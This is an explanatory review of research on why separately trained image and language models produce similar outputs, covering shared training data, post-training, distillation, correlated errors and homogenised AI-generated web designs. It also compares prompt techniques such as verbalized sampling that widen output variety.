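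Repulsion can also fail when it only compares pictures in pairs. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, point out that every pair in a set can be far apart while the whole set varies in only a few ways. They built an example with eight common groups of points on an inner ring and eight rarer groups on an outer ring. Guidance produced only the inner ring. A method that optimised the starting noise by pushing pairs apart recovered the outer groups but lost four of the eight inner ones. Their method, which maximises the volume that the whole set spans, recovered all sixteen.

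## Why do separately built models resemble one another?

Models from different developers may produce similar outputs because they learned from similar data, share an architecture and a training objective, or because some learned from others' answers. In image models, similar data can be enough, since two networks with no training pictures in common can learn almost the same thing. The causes are harder to separate in language models. Supervised fine-tuning seems to contribute most to the similarity of their answers, but it is unclear how much of this comes from copying other models, partly because the leading developers keep their training data secret.

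### Two networks with no pictures in common

Models can produce similar outputs even when they were trained on different examples. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this with celebrity portraits in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. They made pairs of training sets that shared no pictures, trained one diffusion model on each set, and started both models from the same random noise. With up to 100 pictures per set, each model reproduced portraits from its own set. With 100,000 per set, the two models made nearly identical faces that did not resemble any of their training portraits.

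Models can therefore resemble one another without sharing training examples. But both sets came from one collection, so they had much the same mix of faces, poses and lighting. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, examined how much this common mix explains. They trained two kinds of network on each of two separate sets of 30,000 portraits. One was a convolutional network, which works on small neighbourhoods of pixels, and the other was a transformer, which can relate any part of a picture to any other. All four models made similar portraits from the same noise.

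Even a linear denoiser, which involves no neural network, predicted much of the result. It uses only the average picture $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how each pixel varies with every other. If $z$ is the starting noise, scaled to a variance of 1, the finished picture is approximately

$$x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

Two large random samples from one collection have nearly the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so models trained on them turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. Wang and colleagues then divided the portraits so that the two sets had different averages or variances, and the networks trained on them agreed much less. This is strong evidence that shared statistics matter, because the researchers changed the data directly.

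However, the linear theory is incomplete. Networks trained on different datasets produced pictures that differed far more than the theory predicts, and pictures closer to its predictions were only slightly more consistent between datasets (a correlation of 0.24).

### Agreement from the same noise is not low variety

Suppose the brightness of the pictures has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in one training set, and 101 and 19 in the other. By the formula, a noise value of 1.5 gives a brightness of 130 from one model and 129.5 from the other. A noise value of −1 gives 80 and 82. The models agree closely when given the same noise, but each makes both bright and dark pictures as the noise varies. Users normally start from different noise, so this agreement does not make their pictures alike.

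Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, prompted four early versions of Stable Diffusion for a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse, using 1,000 starting noises. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which were trained on the same data, produced closely similar images from 63% of the noises. When the noises differed, almost no images matched, even though the prompt was the same. The study's measure detects near copies, so it could miss a repeated composition, such as a horse that always appears from the side.

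Versions of Stable Diffusion trained on different subsets of the LAION data produced matching images for fewer than 21% of the noise samples. They agreed far less often than the models in the portrait experiments, perhaps because the subsets had different statistics.

If two developers train generators on separate samples of similar pictures, the generators will probably tend to produce the same kinds of images, even if the samples have no picture in common.

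Scarce data can also reduce variety directly. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on 3,000 portraits made smoother faces that were closer to the average face. The effect had disappeared by about 30,000 portraits. It is therefore unlikely to matter for common subjects in commercial generators, but it could affect rare subjects.

### How much does the architecture matter?

Zhang and colleagues compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. The models included convolutional networks and transformers, and their training methods differed. For every pair of models, at least 70% of the starting noises led both to produce nearly the same image.

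Separately trained generative adversarial networks did not produce similar pictures from the same noise. Wang and colleagues explain that nothing in their training ties a particular noise input to a particular picture. Two networks could therefore make exactly the same range of pictures and still turn the same noise into different ones.

The agreement between convolutional networks and transformers does not make architecture irrelevant, because different architectures may share a bias. For a noisy picture $z$, a noise level $\sigma$ and training pictures $x_i$, the prediction that minimises the diffusion training loss is

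$$D^*(z) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert z-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

The ideal solution averages the training pictures, giving more weight to those closest to the noisy input $z$. As the noise shrinks, one weight approaches 1 and the result becomes a copy of a training picture. Two networks that learned this solution from separate sets of pictures could therefore never make the same new face. Actual networks can do so only because they depart from the ideal solution in a similar way.

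*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) brings together several methods that imitate this departure without a neural network. The methods compute averages separately for small patches, so parts of different training pictures can combine into a new one. Their success suggests that many image networks share a tendency to work locally, while the data determine what results.

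Architecture makes a clearer difference in some tasks. When Zhang and colleagues had diffusion models fill in a missing part of a picture, convolutional networks produced outputs similar to one another's, and so did transformers, but outputs were notably less similar between the two kinds.

Models also differ in fine detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained two models on separate sets of 100,000 portraits, then added different amounts of noise to real pictures. With heavy noise, the models changed the pictures in similar directions. At the lowest noise level, the cosine similarity between those directions was only 0.55. The finished pictures still looked alike, so this difference probably has little effect on the repeated layouts that users notice.

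### The same favourites in 105 language models

Language models make a new random draw for each token, so they have no single starting noise to hold constant. Researchers instead compare the models' answers. For the One-Word Census, Parikh collected answers between July and early October 2026 from models by more than twenty developers. Each request was a new conversation with no other instructions.

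To measure how conventional a model is, Parikh compares its answers with those of all the others. The surprisal of an answer $a$ is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{count}(a)+1}{N+V}$$

Here $\mathrm{count}(a)$ is how often the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. An answer scores about 1 bit if half of the other models gave it, and about 2 bits if a quarter did.

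Average scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models from the leading US developers averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese developers 1.59, so the shared favourites are not limited to one country's models. Models that hobbyists had tuned or that play a persona averaged 2.50.

Parikh also gave each model a single vote, its most frequent answer, which makes the comparison with people fairer. In 14 categories, the leading answer got 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The two groups had the same leading answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, so the models did not simply copy people's favourites. However, the people were mostly American students in about 2004, and a broader group might have different favourites.

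### Overlapping web data

Researchers most readily point to shared training data as the explanation. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), 26 models and 500 people answered questions about legal reasonableness, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. The models' answers were more alike than the people's. The paper attributes this to overlapping web data (such as Common Crawl), similar architectures and objectives, and similar post-training, but it does not test any of these causes.

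The image experiments suggest that exact overlap in training data may not matter much. Two companies could collect entirely different web pages, and their models could still learn that people associate trees with oaks.

Word frequency alone does not explain why models give the same answers. Parikh found that, of the words the models gave in each category, the leading answer was the most common in text in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the leading answers would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%.

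The test does not rule out the training data as a cause, because a word's overall frequency is a poor guide to how often it appears as an example of its category. "Potato" is common in recipes, but "carrot" may be more likely to appear as the typical vegetable in a children's book or a language lesson.

Base models provide better evidence of a shared leaning. Parikh took about six leading answers in each category and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. That answer was the census favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance. The models came from three developers, so separately assembled pretraining data seem to create many of the same preferences, though text by earlier assistants in those data could explain some of the similarity.

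### Common training recipes

Post-training makes these shared preferences much stronger. Parikh gave the same requests to open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows the share of answers that matched the census favourite.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
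| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect in all three. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer questions, since base models often continue the text in some other way. Fine-tuning mostly made the model more likely to give answers it already favoured. It did not make the census favourite the most probable candidate in more categories. In the largest model, the favourite was the most probable candidate in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, while its share of the candidates' total probability rose from 44% to 58%.

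The word "serendipity" is an exception. The largest Olmo base model never produced it in 199 attempts at "Pick a word", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these involve an imaginary tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". A few model-written examples may therefore have led Olmo to produce the same word that other assistants favour, but nobody has removed them and retrained the model to check. The smaller Olmo and Tülu models never produced the word in 50 attempts at any stage.

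Developers also make similar choices about how their models run. Across 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the developer's default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to make many models more likely to give the obvious answer, even when the task is as simple as naming a tree.

A shared architecture is harder to rule out because nearly all these models are transformers that predict the next token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models are partial exceptions in the census. They combine transformer layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The largest scored 1.25 bits and the smallest 2.09, well within the range of ordinary transformers.

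This is weak evidence against architecture as the main cause, since the models still contain transformer layers and went through the usual kinds of post-training. A better test would be to train a transformer and a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once, on the same data and compare their most common answers.

### Learning from one another's answers

Distillation can make models write alike. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. They then trained a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart. Its accuracy was 59.8%, little better than guessing, compared with 96.5% before this fine-tuning.

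In the reverse experiment, one copy of a Qwen base model was fine-tuned on answers by Llama's assistant and another copy on answers by Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the source of the example answers influenced the outputs more than the base model did.

The same technique is less reliable for working out whether one model learned from another. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on text from five models and then gave it text from a sixth. The classifier has to choose one of the five models it knows, so two models may also match because both learned from similar text or because both write in a generic way. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT when Grok was the sixth model. When ChatGPT was the sixth, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a small and newer model that ChatGPT is very unlikely to have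 learned from.

Training on text written by other models does not always make a model's answers more conventional. Phi-4 was trained on a large amount of such text, yet it was the least conventional model in the census, and 32% of its answers appeared in no other model's output. At a temperature of 0, its surprisal fell from 5.30 to 3.32 bits, which was still the highest.

Two DeepSeek releases built on the same pretrained model also differ greatly in how often they repeat an answer. V3-0324, which was trained partly on answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories. V3.2 did so in only 7. V3.2 was also trained on model-written reasoning, so the content of such examples and the rest of the training must matter as well.

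It is hard to tell how much distillation happens between commercial developers. Some open projects, such as Olmo 3, disclose it, but the companies behind the leading assistants publish neither their pretraining data nor their example answers. Text written by other companies' assistants can also enter the data unnoticed through the web.

### Making the same mistakes

Models might agree on good answers because the answers are good, so shared mistakes are more informative. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

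| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a very low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and everyone who misses it chooses them with probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%. If two people independently miss the question, they will choose the same wrong option $0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 60\%$ of the time. The HELM result could therefore arise without any link between the models. A better baseline would be how often two people choose the same wrong option when both miss a question.

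On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement between two models, and having the same base architecture with 7.6 points more. The architecture figure probably includes the effect of shared parameters, since many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same few open models.

More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would be expected to choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging despite their surface differences. Another possibility is that strong models mainly miss questions with especially tempting wrong options or an incorrect official answer.

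One pair on the HELM leaderboard shows how little outsiders can know about proprietary models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A common origin or an error in the leaderboard's records would explain the match.

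Shared mistakes limit the benefit of consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Including weaker models in the vote may explain some of the shortfall.

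### Why classifiers can still tell models apart

Separately built models resemble one another, but their responses differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Sun and colleagues trained one on answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy was still 87.3% with four base models, so some differences exist before post-training.

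The researchers then removed different kinds of information from the assistants' answers and trained a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headers and lists | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers summarised by another model | 58.1% |

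Word choice alone was nearly enough to identify the model. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude used "according to" and "based on". The model could be identified from the first token alone with about 50% accuracy.

Models in the same family tend to share these habits. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on one model recognised that model's texts on unfamiliar subjects better than it recognised other models' texts on familiar ones. Related models also resemble one another in content. Parikh found that they share particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict.

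Models can have recognisable styles and still express similar ideas, as Qiu and colleagues found when they compared form with meaning. The result for summaries is better evidence of differences in content, because summarising removes much of the original wording. Accuracy on summaries was 58.1%, well above chance, so the assistants probably differ somewhat in what they mention. However, a summary can also preserve differences in how detailed the original answers were.

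## How can a prompt narrow the range of designs?

A short prompt leaves most design decisions to the model, which tends to make them much the same way each time. Many people who send similar short requests therefore get similar designs. The hidden markers that chat software adds to a prompt, examples for the model to follow, and style words that suggest one dominant look also narrow the range directly.

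### What a brief leaves open

A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open choices that affect the result. Nearly every design request is underspecified, because a complete description of a page would be almost as long as its code. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brief for a screen where a clinic's administrator manages staff permissions. The brief fixed the navigation, colours, type sizes and components, but the paper lists 51 different structures that a competent designer could still defend, such as a table of people with a pop-up menu, or a list of staff beside a map of their roles.

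A language model rated how conventional each choice was, and its ratings served as weights. The most likely structure got only 8.3% of the probability, and the effective number of structures was about 41. Two designers drawing independently from this distribution would choose the same structure 3% of the time. The weights are assumptions, not a record of what designers do, but the example shows that an open brief need not lead to similar designs. If a model instead gave one structure 80% of the probability, two users would both get it 64% of the time.

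*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) measured both effects in programming tasks by comparing complete task descriptions with versions that left out details. The vaguer descriptions made a model's programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. Yet for most vague tasks, the models still produced only one interpretation. All ten sampled programs did the same thing in 50.3% to 73.0% of these tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. A user who saw ten matching programs could not tell from them that the request was ambiguous.

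### Defaults for a landing page

The prompt "Make a landing page for my bakery" specifies the kind of page and business but leaves the layout, typefaces, colours and tone of the text to the model. Other bakeries that send the same prompt get pages drawn from the same distribution.

In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) analysed 73 promotional websites that a class of graduate students had built with AI tools, each for a different real business. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language requests, and the grading rewarded original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

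| Choice | Most common results on the 73 websites |
|---|---|
| Layout | A large banner above a grid of uniform cards (21 sites) |
| Heading typeface | Playfair Display (24 sites), Cormorant Garamond (12) |
| Body typeface | Inter (36 sites), DM Sans (9) |
| Colour | Neutral tones over 63% of the page on average, often with a warm or earthy accent (28 sites) or a blue one (11) |

The card layout appeared on the sites of two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card-rewards app. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about its site's layout. The study did not measure tone, but Jiang and colleagues found shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone", which suggests that marketing text has defaults too.

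Developers know about these habits. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025), a guide on Anthropic's website, describes the designs Claude produces without guidance as "generic" and "conservative". Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, an add-on for Claude, steers it away from purple gradients and standard system fonts. A copy of the add-on's instructions in Mintlify's *frontend design* lists Inter, Roboto and Arial as overused.

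One default style can replace another, and if every user receives the new one, the pages are as alike as before. According to *claude prompting best practices*, a personal wiki that summarises Anthropic's advice, Claude Opus 4.7 favours cream backgrounds, serif headings and a terracotta accent. The instructions in *WebViSE* (2026), a project on website generation, warn against dark and neon colour schemes that nobody requested, and against automatically replacing them with beige or cream.

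Without an outside comparison, it is unclear how much of the similarity among the student websites comes from AI. Boussioux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goree and colleagues, which found that websites had been growing more alike since 2007, partly because of shared frameworks. The students also had the same teacher, examples and grading criteria.

The study's headline claim, that 73 businesses got roughly a dozen designs, needs caution as well. It comes from a version of the Vendi score that depends only on the number of sites $n$ and the average squared similarity $\overline{s^2}$ between pairs:

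$$V = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{s^2}}$$

The score was 12.0, but this does not mean that 12 designs kept recurring. The score would be only about 15 even if every pair of sites had the average similarity of 0.228 and no group therefore stood out as alike. The counts of typefaces and layouts are easier to interpret.

### Does the design change when the brief does?

Design Creativity Bench tests current models more systematically. Rusia and colleagues wrote 80 tasks, each with two briefs that shared a goal and a type of screen but differed in product domain and content. One brief, for example, was for a mortgage application form for a company called Hearthline, and included the borrower's name, the address and the sums involved. No brief mentioned visual style or how to organise the page. Fifteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, designed a page for each of the 160 briefs.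 Human designers worked from the same briefs.

To compare two pages, software divides each into sections such as tables and navigation bars, then matches the sections that look most alike. Large sections near the top count for more. Rusia and colleagues trained the measure to ignore changes in wording, icons and spacing but to respond to changes in structure. The similarity of two pages is

$$S = 0.9\,S_{\text{structure}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{colour}}$$

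and their difference is $1 - S$. Two pages with identical structures can therefore differ by at most 0.1, however different their colours. When three reviewers judged which of two pairs was more alike, the measure matched their pooled choice in 82.5% of the clear cases. The reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time.

| Pair of designs | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Same brief, two different models | 0.592 |
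| Same brief, a person and a model | 0.764 |
| Same goal but a different domain and content, one model | 0.581 |
| Same goal but a different domain and content, two human designs | 0.902 |
| Unrelated tasks, one model | 0.811 |

A model's designs for two briefs with different domains and content were about as similar as two models' designs for the same brief. The models could produce more varied structures, since their designs for unrelated tasks differed by 0.811, but changing the type of business was usually not enough to produce that variety.

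A model can have a distinctive style and still produce similar designs for different briefs. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other models (0.646) but changed least between paired briefs (0.472). Across the 15 models, the two measures were essentially unrelated (correlation −0.13). GPT-6 Astra might suit someone who wants a page unlike those made with other models, but two of its users in different industries could get very similar pages.

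The gap between models and people is less certain than it appears from these figures. Each model was compared with itself, but the human set came from several designers, so the figure of 0.902 does not measure how much one designer repeats the same ideas. The designers also adapted layouts from public galleries, while the models had no such references. Two human pages could therefore differ because they started from different layouts, before the change of business had any effect.

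The comparison on a single brief sets a human design against a model's design, so it shows that people's pages differ from models' pages, but not whether people's pages differ from one another. The models were not prompted for variety, so the results describe their default behaviour, not how varied their designs could be. Rusia and colleagues also work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools.

A page can differ from others because it is wrong, so large differences are not always a good sign. Each of the 15 models met more than 90% of the requirements in its briefs on average, and human designs met 98.0%. In an extended test of 18 other models, Seed 1.6 Flash differed from the original 15 by 0.810, more than people did, but met only 73.7% of the requirements. The human designs are a useful reference because they were both varied and accurate.

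Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) also report convergence in *Design Theater*, but their evidence is weaker. They gave 24 prompts to five design tools and measured the average distance between each pair of tools. The distances fell in a narrow range, from 0.119 to 0.151 for overall appearance and from 0.181 to 0.211 for layout, while colours varied more. This shows that all the pairs were about equally far apart, but it doesn't show that the tools' designs were close to each other, because there were no human designs for comparison.

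### Where choices disappear between request and page

Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language instead of writing code. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided the process into stages after reviewing 63 articles and online posts and trying six tools. The user chooses a tool and writes a prompt. The model fills gaps in the prompt with assumptions and writes the code, and the platform displays the page. The user then asks for changes until satisfied with the page, and may publish it.

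Shin and colleagues consider the first prompt and later requests for changes critical because that is when a user can reject a default. Two of the six tools went straight from the prompt to a finished page. The other four showed a plan first, but only Replit asked for more detail when a prompt was too short. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how similar the pages are. However, Boussioux and colleagues recorded nine of their students thinking aloud as they worked, and some of the losses can be seen in those recordings.

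The first intentions were lost before the model received a prompt. In eight rounds of prompting, the students mentioned 38 intentions aloud but typed only 27 of them. One they left out was a wish to avoid AI-generated images. The sample is tiny, but an intention left out of the prompt cannot affect the design.

The students left more choices unexamined once the page appeared. Only 15 of their 440 spoken judgments concerned originality, and in 14 of 54 rounds they said nothing about the result. Their requests also became smaller. At first every prompt asked the tool to build something, but later only 11% did, and 56% asked for more or less of some quality, often in general terms such as "professional" or "modern". An AI model did the first coding of these recordings, and people had not finished checking the coding.

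Students could not easily notice the similarity, because each saw only one site and not the other 72. Their sense of having led the work had almost no correlation with how different their sites were from the rest (0.06). The tools' explanations may not help either. Imteyaz and colleagues checked five tools' descriptions of their designs and found that roughly a quarter of the stated features were missing from the page or only partly there.

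### Details, style words and examples

A more detailed prompt can make a single design less generic. In *The Prompt Richness Index* (2026), 23 architecture students used image generators to make images of a restaurant on a sloping riverbank. The researchers scored the 55 prompts for details such as subject, style, composition and lighting, and three experienced tutors scored the images without seeing the prompts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.940. Four students wrote sparse prompts, and their images looked generic.

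This is evidence about richness, not variety, because the scores do not compare one student's images with another's. Students who write better prompts may also choose better images to submit, and all the students could use different generators.

Adding detail to prompts can make a whole collection of designs more varied if the details differ from prompt to prompt. In the terms of Xie and Xie's formula, a detail usually reduces variation within a context but can increase variation between contexts. If a hundred bakeries each describe their own building, history and customers, their pages may differ more. If all hundred add "modern and professional", their pages may be more alike than if they had added nothing. For example, if those words raise the share of pages with a particular look from 40% to 80%, the chance that two bakeries both get it rises from 16% to 64%.

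When Shin and colleagues asked for a website for a Japanese retail chain, the models produced a minimalist page with an explanation that this was a Japanese preference, although websites in Japan often contain a lot of information. They expect a similar problem with a café in São Paulo, where a model might produce the muted colours and plain typefaces of a fashionable Western coffee shop. In both cases the words allow many designs, but one association dominates. This resembles the mismatch between captions and prompts in image generation, where a plain word mostly matches the standard version of a thing.

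An example in the prompt can narrow the range further because it specifies many design choices at once. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), a system that generates websites for training AI agents, uses a model to read the colours, typefaces, spacing and button styles from a screenshot of a real website, then applies them to every page of the new site. This makes the pages within a site match, and using different screenshots keeps the sites varied. But if thousands of users attached a screenshot of the same admired company's website, their sites would look alike.

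Language models respond to written examples too. In experiments by Fortier and colleagues, a base model produced a much more conventional metaphor after a prompt containing three conventional metaphors than after one containing three unusual ones. So a user who includes one sample slogan to show the desired length may also get back its rhythm and imagery.

### The hidden markers around a chat

Chat software wraps each request in a template, a set of usually hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether these markers reduce variety. They gave five assistants, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same requests with and without the template.

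Requests without the template produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 continued short stories, the average embedding distance between its answers was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. In another test, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but without it many were also about sport, health and politics. Raising the temperature increased variety less when the template was present.

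Replacing the official markers with meaningless ones did little to increase variety. Plain labels for the user and the assistant gave somewhat more variety, but clearly less than the bare request. The markers likely reduce variety because they came before every example answer in fine-tuning, so they strongly signal that an assistant's reply should follow. Assistant-style openings have a similar effect on base models.

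Yun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small Llama model on the same examples with and without the template's markers. When they trained and prompted the model without the markers, its answers were more varied on eight of nine tasks. The example answers therefore do not account for all of the narrowing.

When the template was removed from a model trained with it, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24%, and success at following checkable instructions fell from 31% to 16%. So some of the extra variety is probably text that did not do what the user asked. The model trained without markers avoided this problem, scoring 44% on the mathematics problems and 31% on the instructions. But these are small models from 2025 or earlier, and people who use an ordinary chat website cannot remove the template.

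A required technical format could narrow designs in a similar way. Shin and colleagues note that models learned from a web full of pages built with Bootstrap and Tailwind, two popular design frameworks, and may fall back on the same standard components. If so, a request for code in either framework would produce its usual look, although they did not measure this.

### When a constraint is what the user wants

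A narrow range is often useful. A company wants the pages of its website to match, and people find a settings page more easily if it looks like others they have used. Defaults also save effort. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, though inconsistently, and that putting every requirement into one prompt made results worse. A very long brief written to remove all the defaults could therefore produce a poorer page.

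The businesses in the student project seemed content with familiar designs. In 65 accounts of feedback, owners asked for changes such as correct opening hours, and customers reported features that did not work. Nobody asked for a site that looked less like others, and a pizza restaurant adopted its page as the official one. But these people were seeing a single design for the first time. Boussioux and colleagues cite research on product design in which people preferred typical designs at first but warmed to unusual ones after seeing them repeatedly. A bakery's regular customers and competitors might therefore judge its page differently than its owner does.

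It also matters whether the user chose the constraint. A bakery that names its brand colours wants them in every draft but can still leave the layout open. WebViSE's instructions keep a palette if the user asked for it or the subject requires it. Otherwise, they specify only what the colours must do, such as keep the text readable.

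## How can a prompt widen the range, and at what cost?

A prompt can widen the range by asking for several different answers, by giving the model unusual material to work from, or by ruling out its usual answers. All three methods have increased variety in experiments. But if many people copy the same prompt, their results may converge on a new common answer. The methods can also use more computation, and some make answers weaker or even wrong.

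The table rewrites the request "Make a landing page for my bakery" in six ways.

| Method | Rewritten brief |
|---|---|
| Several answers at once | "Describe five landing pages for my bakery, each with a different layout and mood." |
| Stated probabilities | "Describe five landing pages for my bakery and give the probability of each. Include only pages with a probability below 10%." |
| Persona | "You design posters for a folk museum. Make a landing page for my bakery." |
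| Random words or outside facts | "Make a landing page for my bakery. It is in an old fire station and opens at 4 a.m. for taxi drivers." |
| Planning first | "List 20 directions for my bakery's page, one line each. Change any that are alike, then build number 13." |
| Naming defaults to avoid | "Make a landing page for my bakery without a cream background, serif headings or a grid of cards." |

Most of the evidence comes from stories, metaphors and survey answers, so the gains for web pages could be larger or smaller.

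### Describing a range instead of drawing from it

When GPT-4o had to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests ten prompts that might fix this, using five simple targets such as a fair coin. Eight of the prompts asked for one answer per call, and most added help such as a warning about the bias, examples or step-by-step reasoning. With these eight, 43% to 52% of the answers would have had to change to match the target. The other two asked for a whole list of draws or for the probability of each option, and that share fell to 3%.

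Reasoning did not help because a model that plans to use a random number must first choose one. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

Asking for a list probably works better than asking in separate conversations because the model's input includes the items it has already written. If a list of different metaphors starts with "time is a river", the most likely second item is a different metaphor. In a separate conversation, the input doesn't include the first answer, so the river is again the most likely choice.

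Describing looks easier with these targets than it usually is, because the prompt stated the correct distribution and the model only had to repeat it. Opinion surveys are a harder test. When GPT-4o directly estimated how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, 22% of the answers would have had to change to match the real results. When it answered each question in the role of 100 different people, the error was 46%. On the 25 questions where its direct estimates were worst, their error was 34%, still lower than the 49% for the role-played answers.

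Direct estimates are therefore the better basis for a realistic range, but they contain large errors, and checking them for a group requires survey data on that group. They also omit any options the model doesn't generate.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias theory, turned this idea into a general method called verbalized sampling. In their standard prompt, the user asks for five responses, each with a probability, drawn either from the full range or only from its unlikely end. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, and a model asked for five gives a typical list, but a model asked for jokes with probabilities can give an estimate of the distribution it learned in pretraining.

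One test supports this directly. When asked for US states with probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities that, when averaged, were close to how often each state's name appears in a public pretraining corpus (KL divergence of 0.12). When asked for a single state, it kept returning a few names, such as California and Texas.

The theory is less convincing for stories. The chance of a model writing any particular 200-word story word for word is tiny, so a stated probability of 8% can only be a rough rating of how ordinary the idea is.

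The main experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For every prompt, the researchers collected 30 answers, five per call. Semantic diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with verbalized sampling as with requests for one answer at a time. For example, single requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song.

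People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table's middle column shows results for a prompt that requested five answers without probabilities.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list produced 93% of the total gain, so the probabilities added little. For poems, the list produced about a third of it, and for stories almost none.

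*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does no better than a plain list, and sometimes does worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them when asked for a plain list of up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. Adding probabilities slightly raised a small Llama model's coverage, from 92.4% to 93.8%. GPT-4o covered only 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt, which goes in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). It covered 76.3% when the system prompt asked for a plain list instead, so the position of the instruction mattered more than the probabilities.

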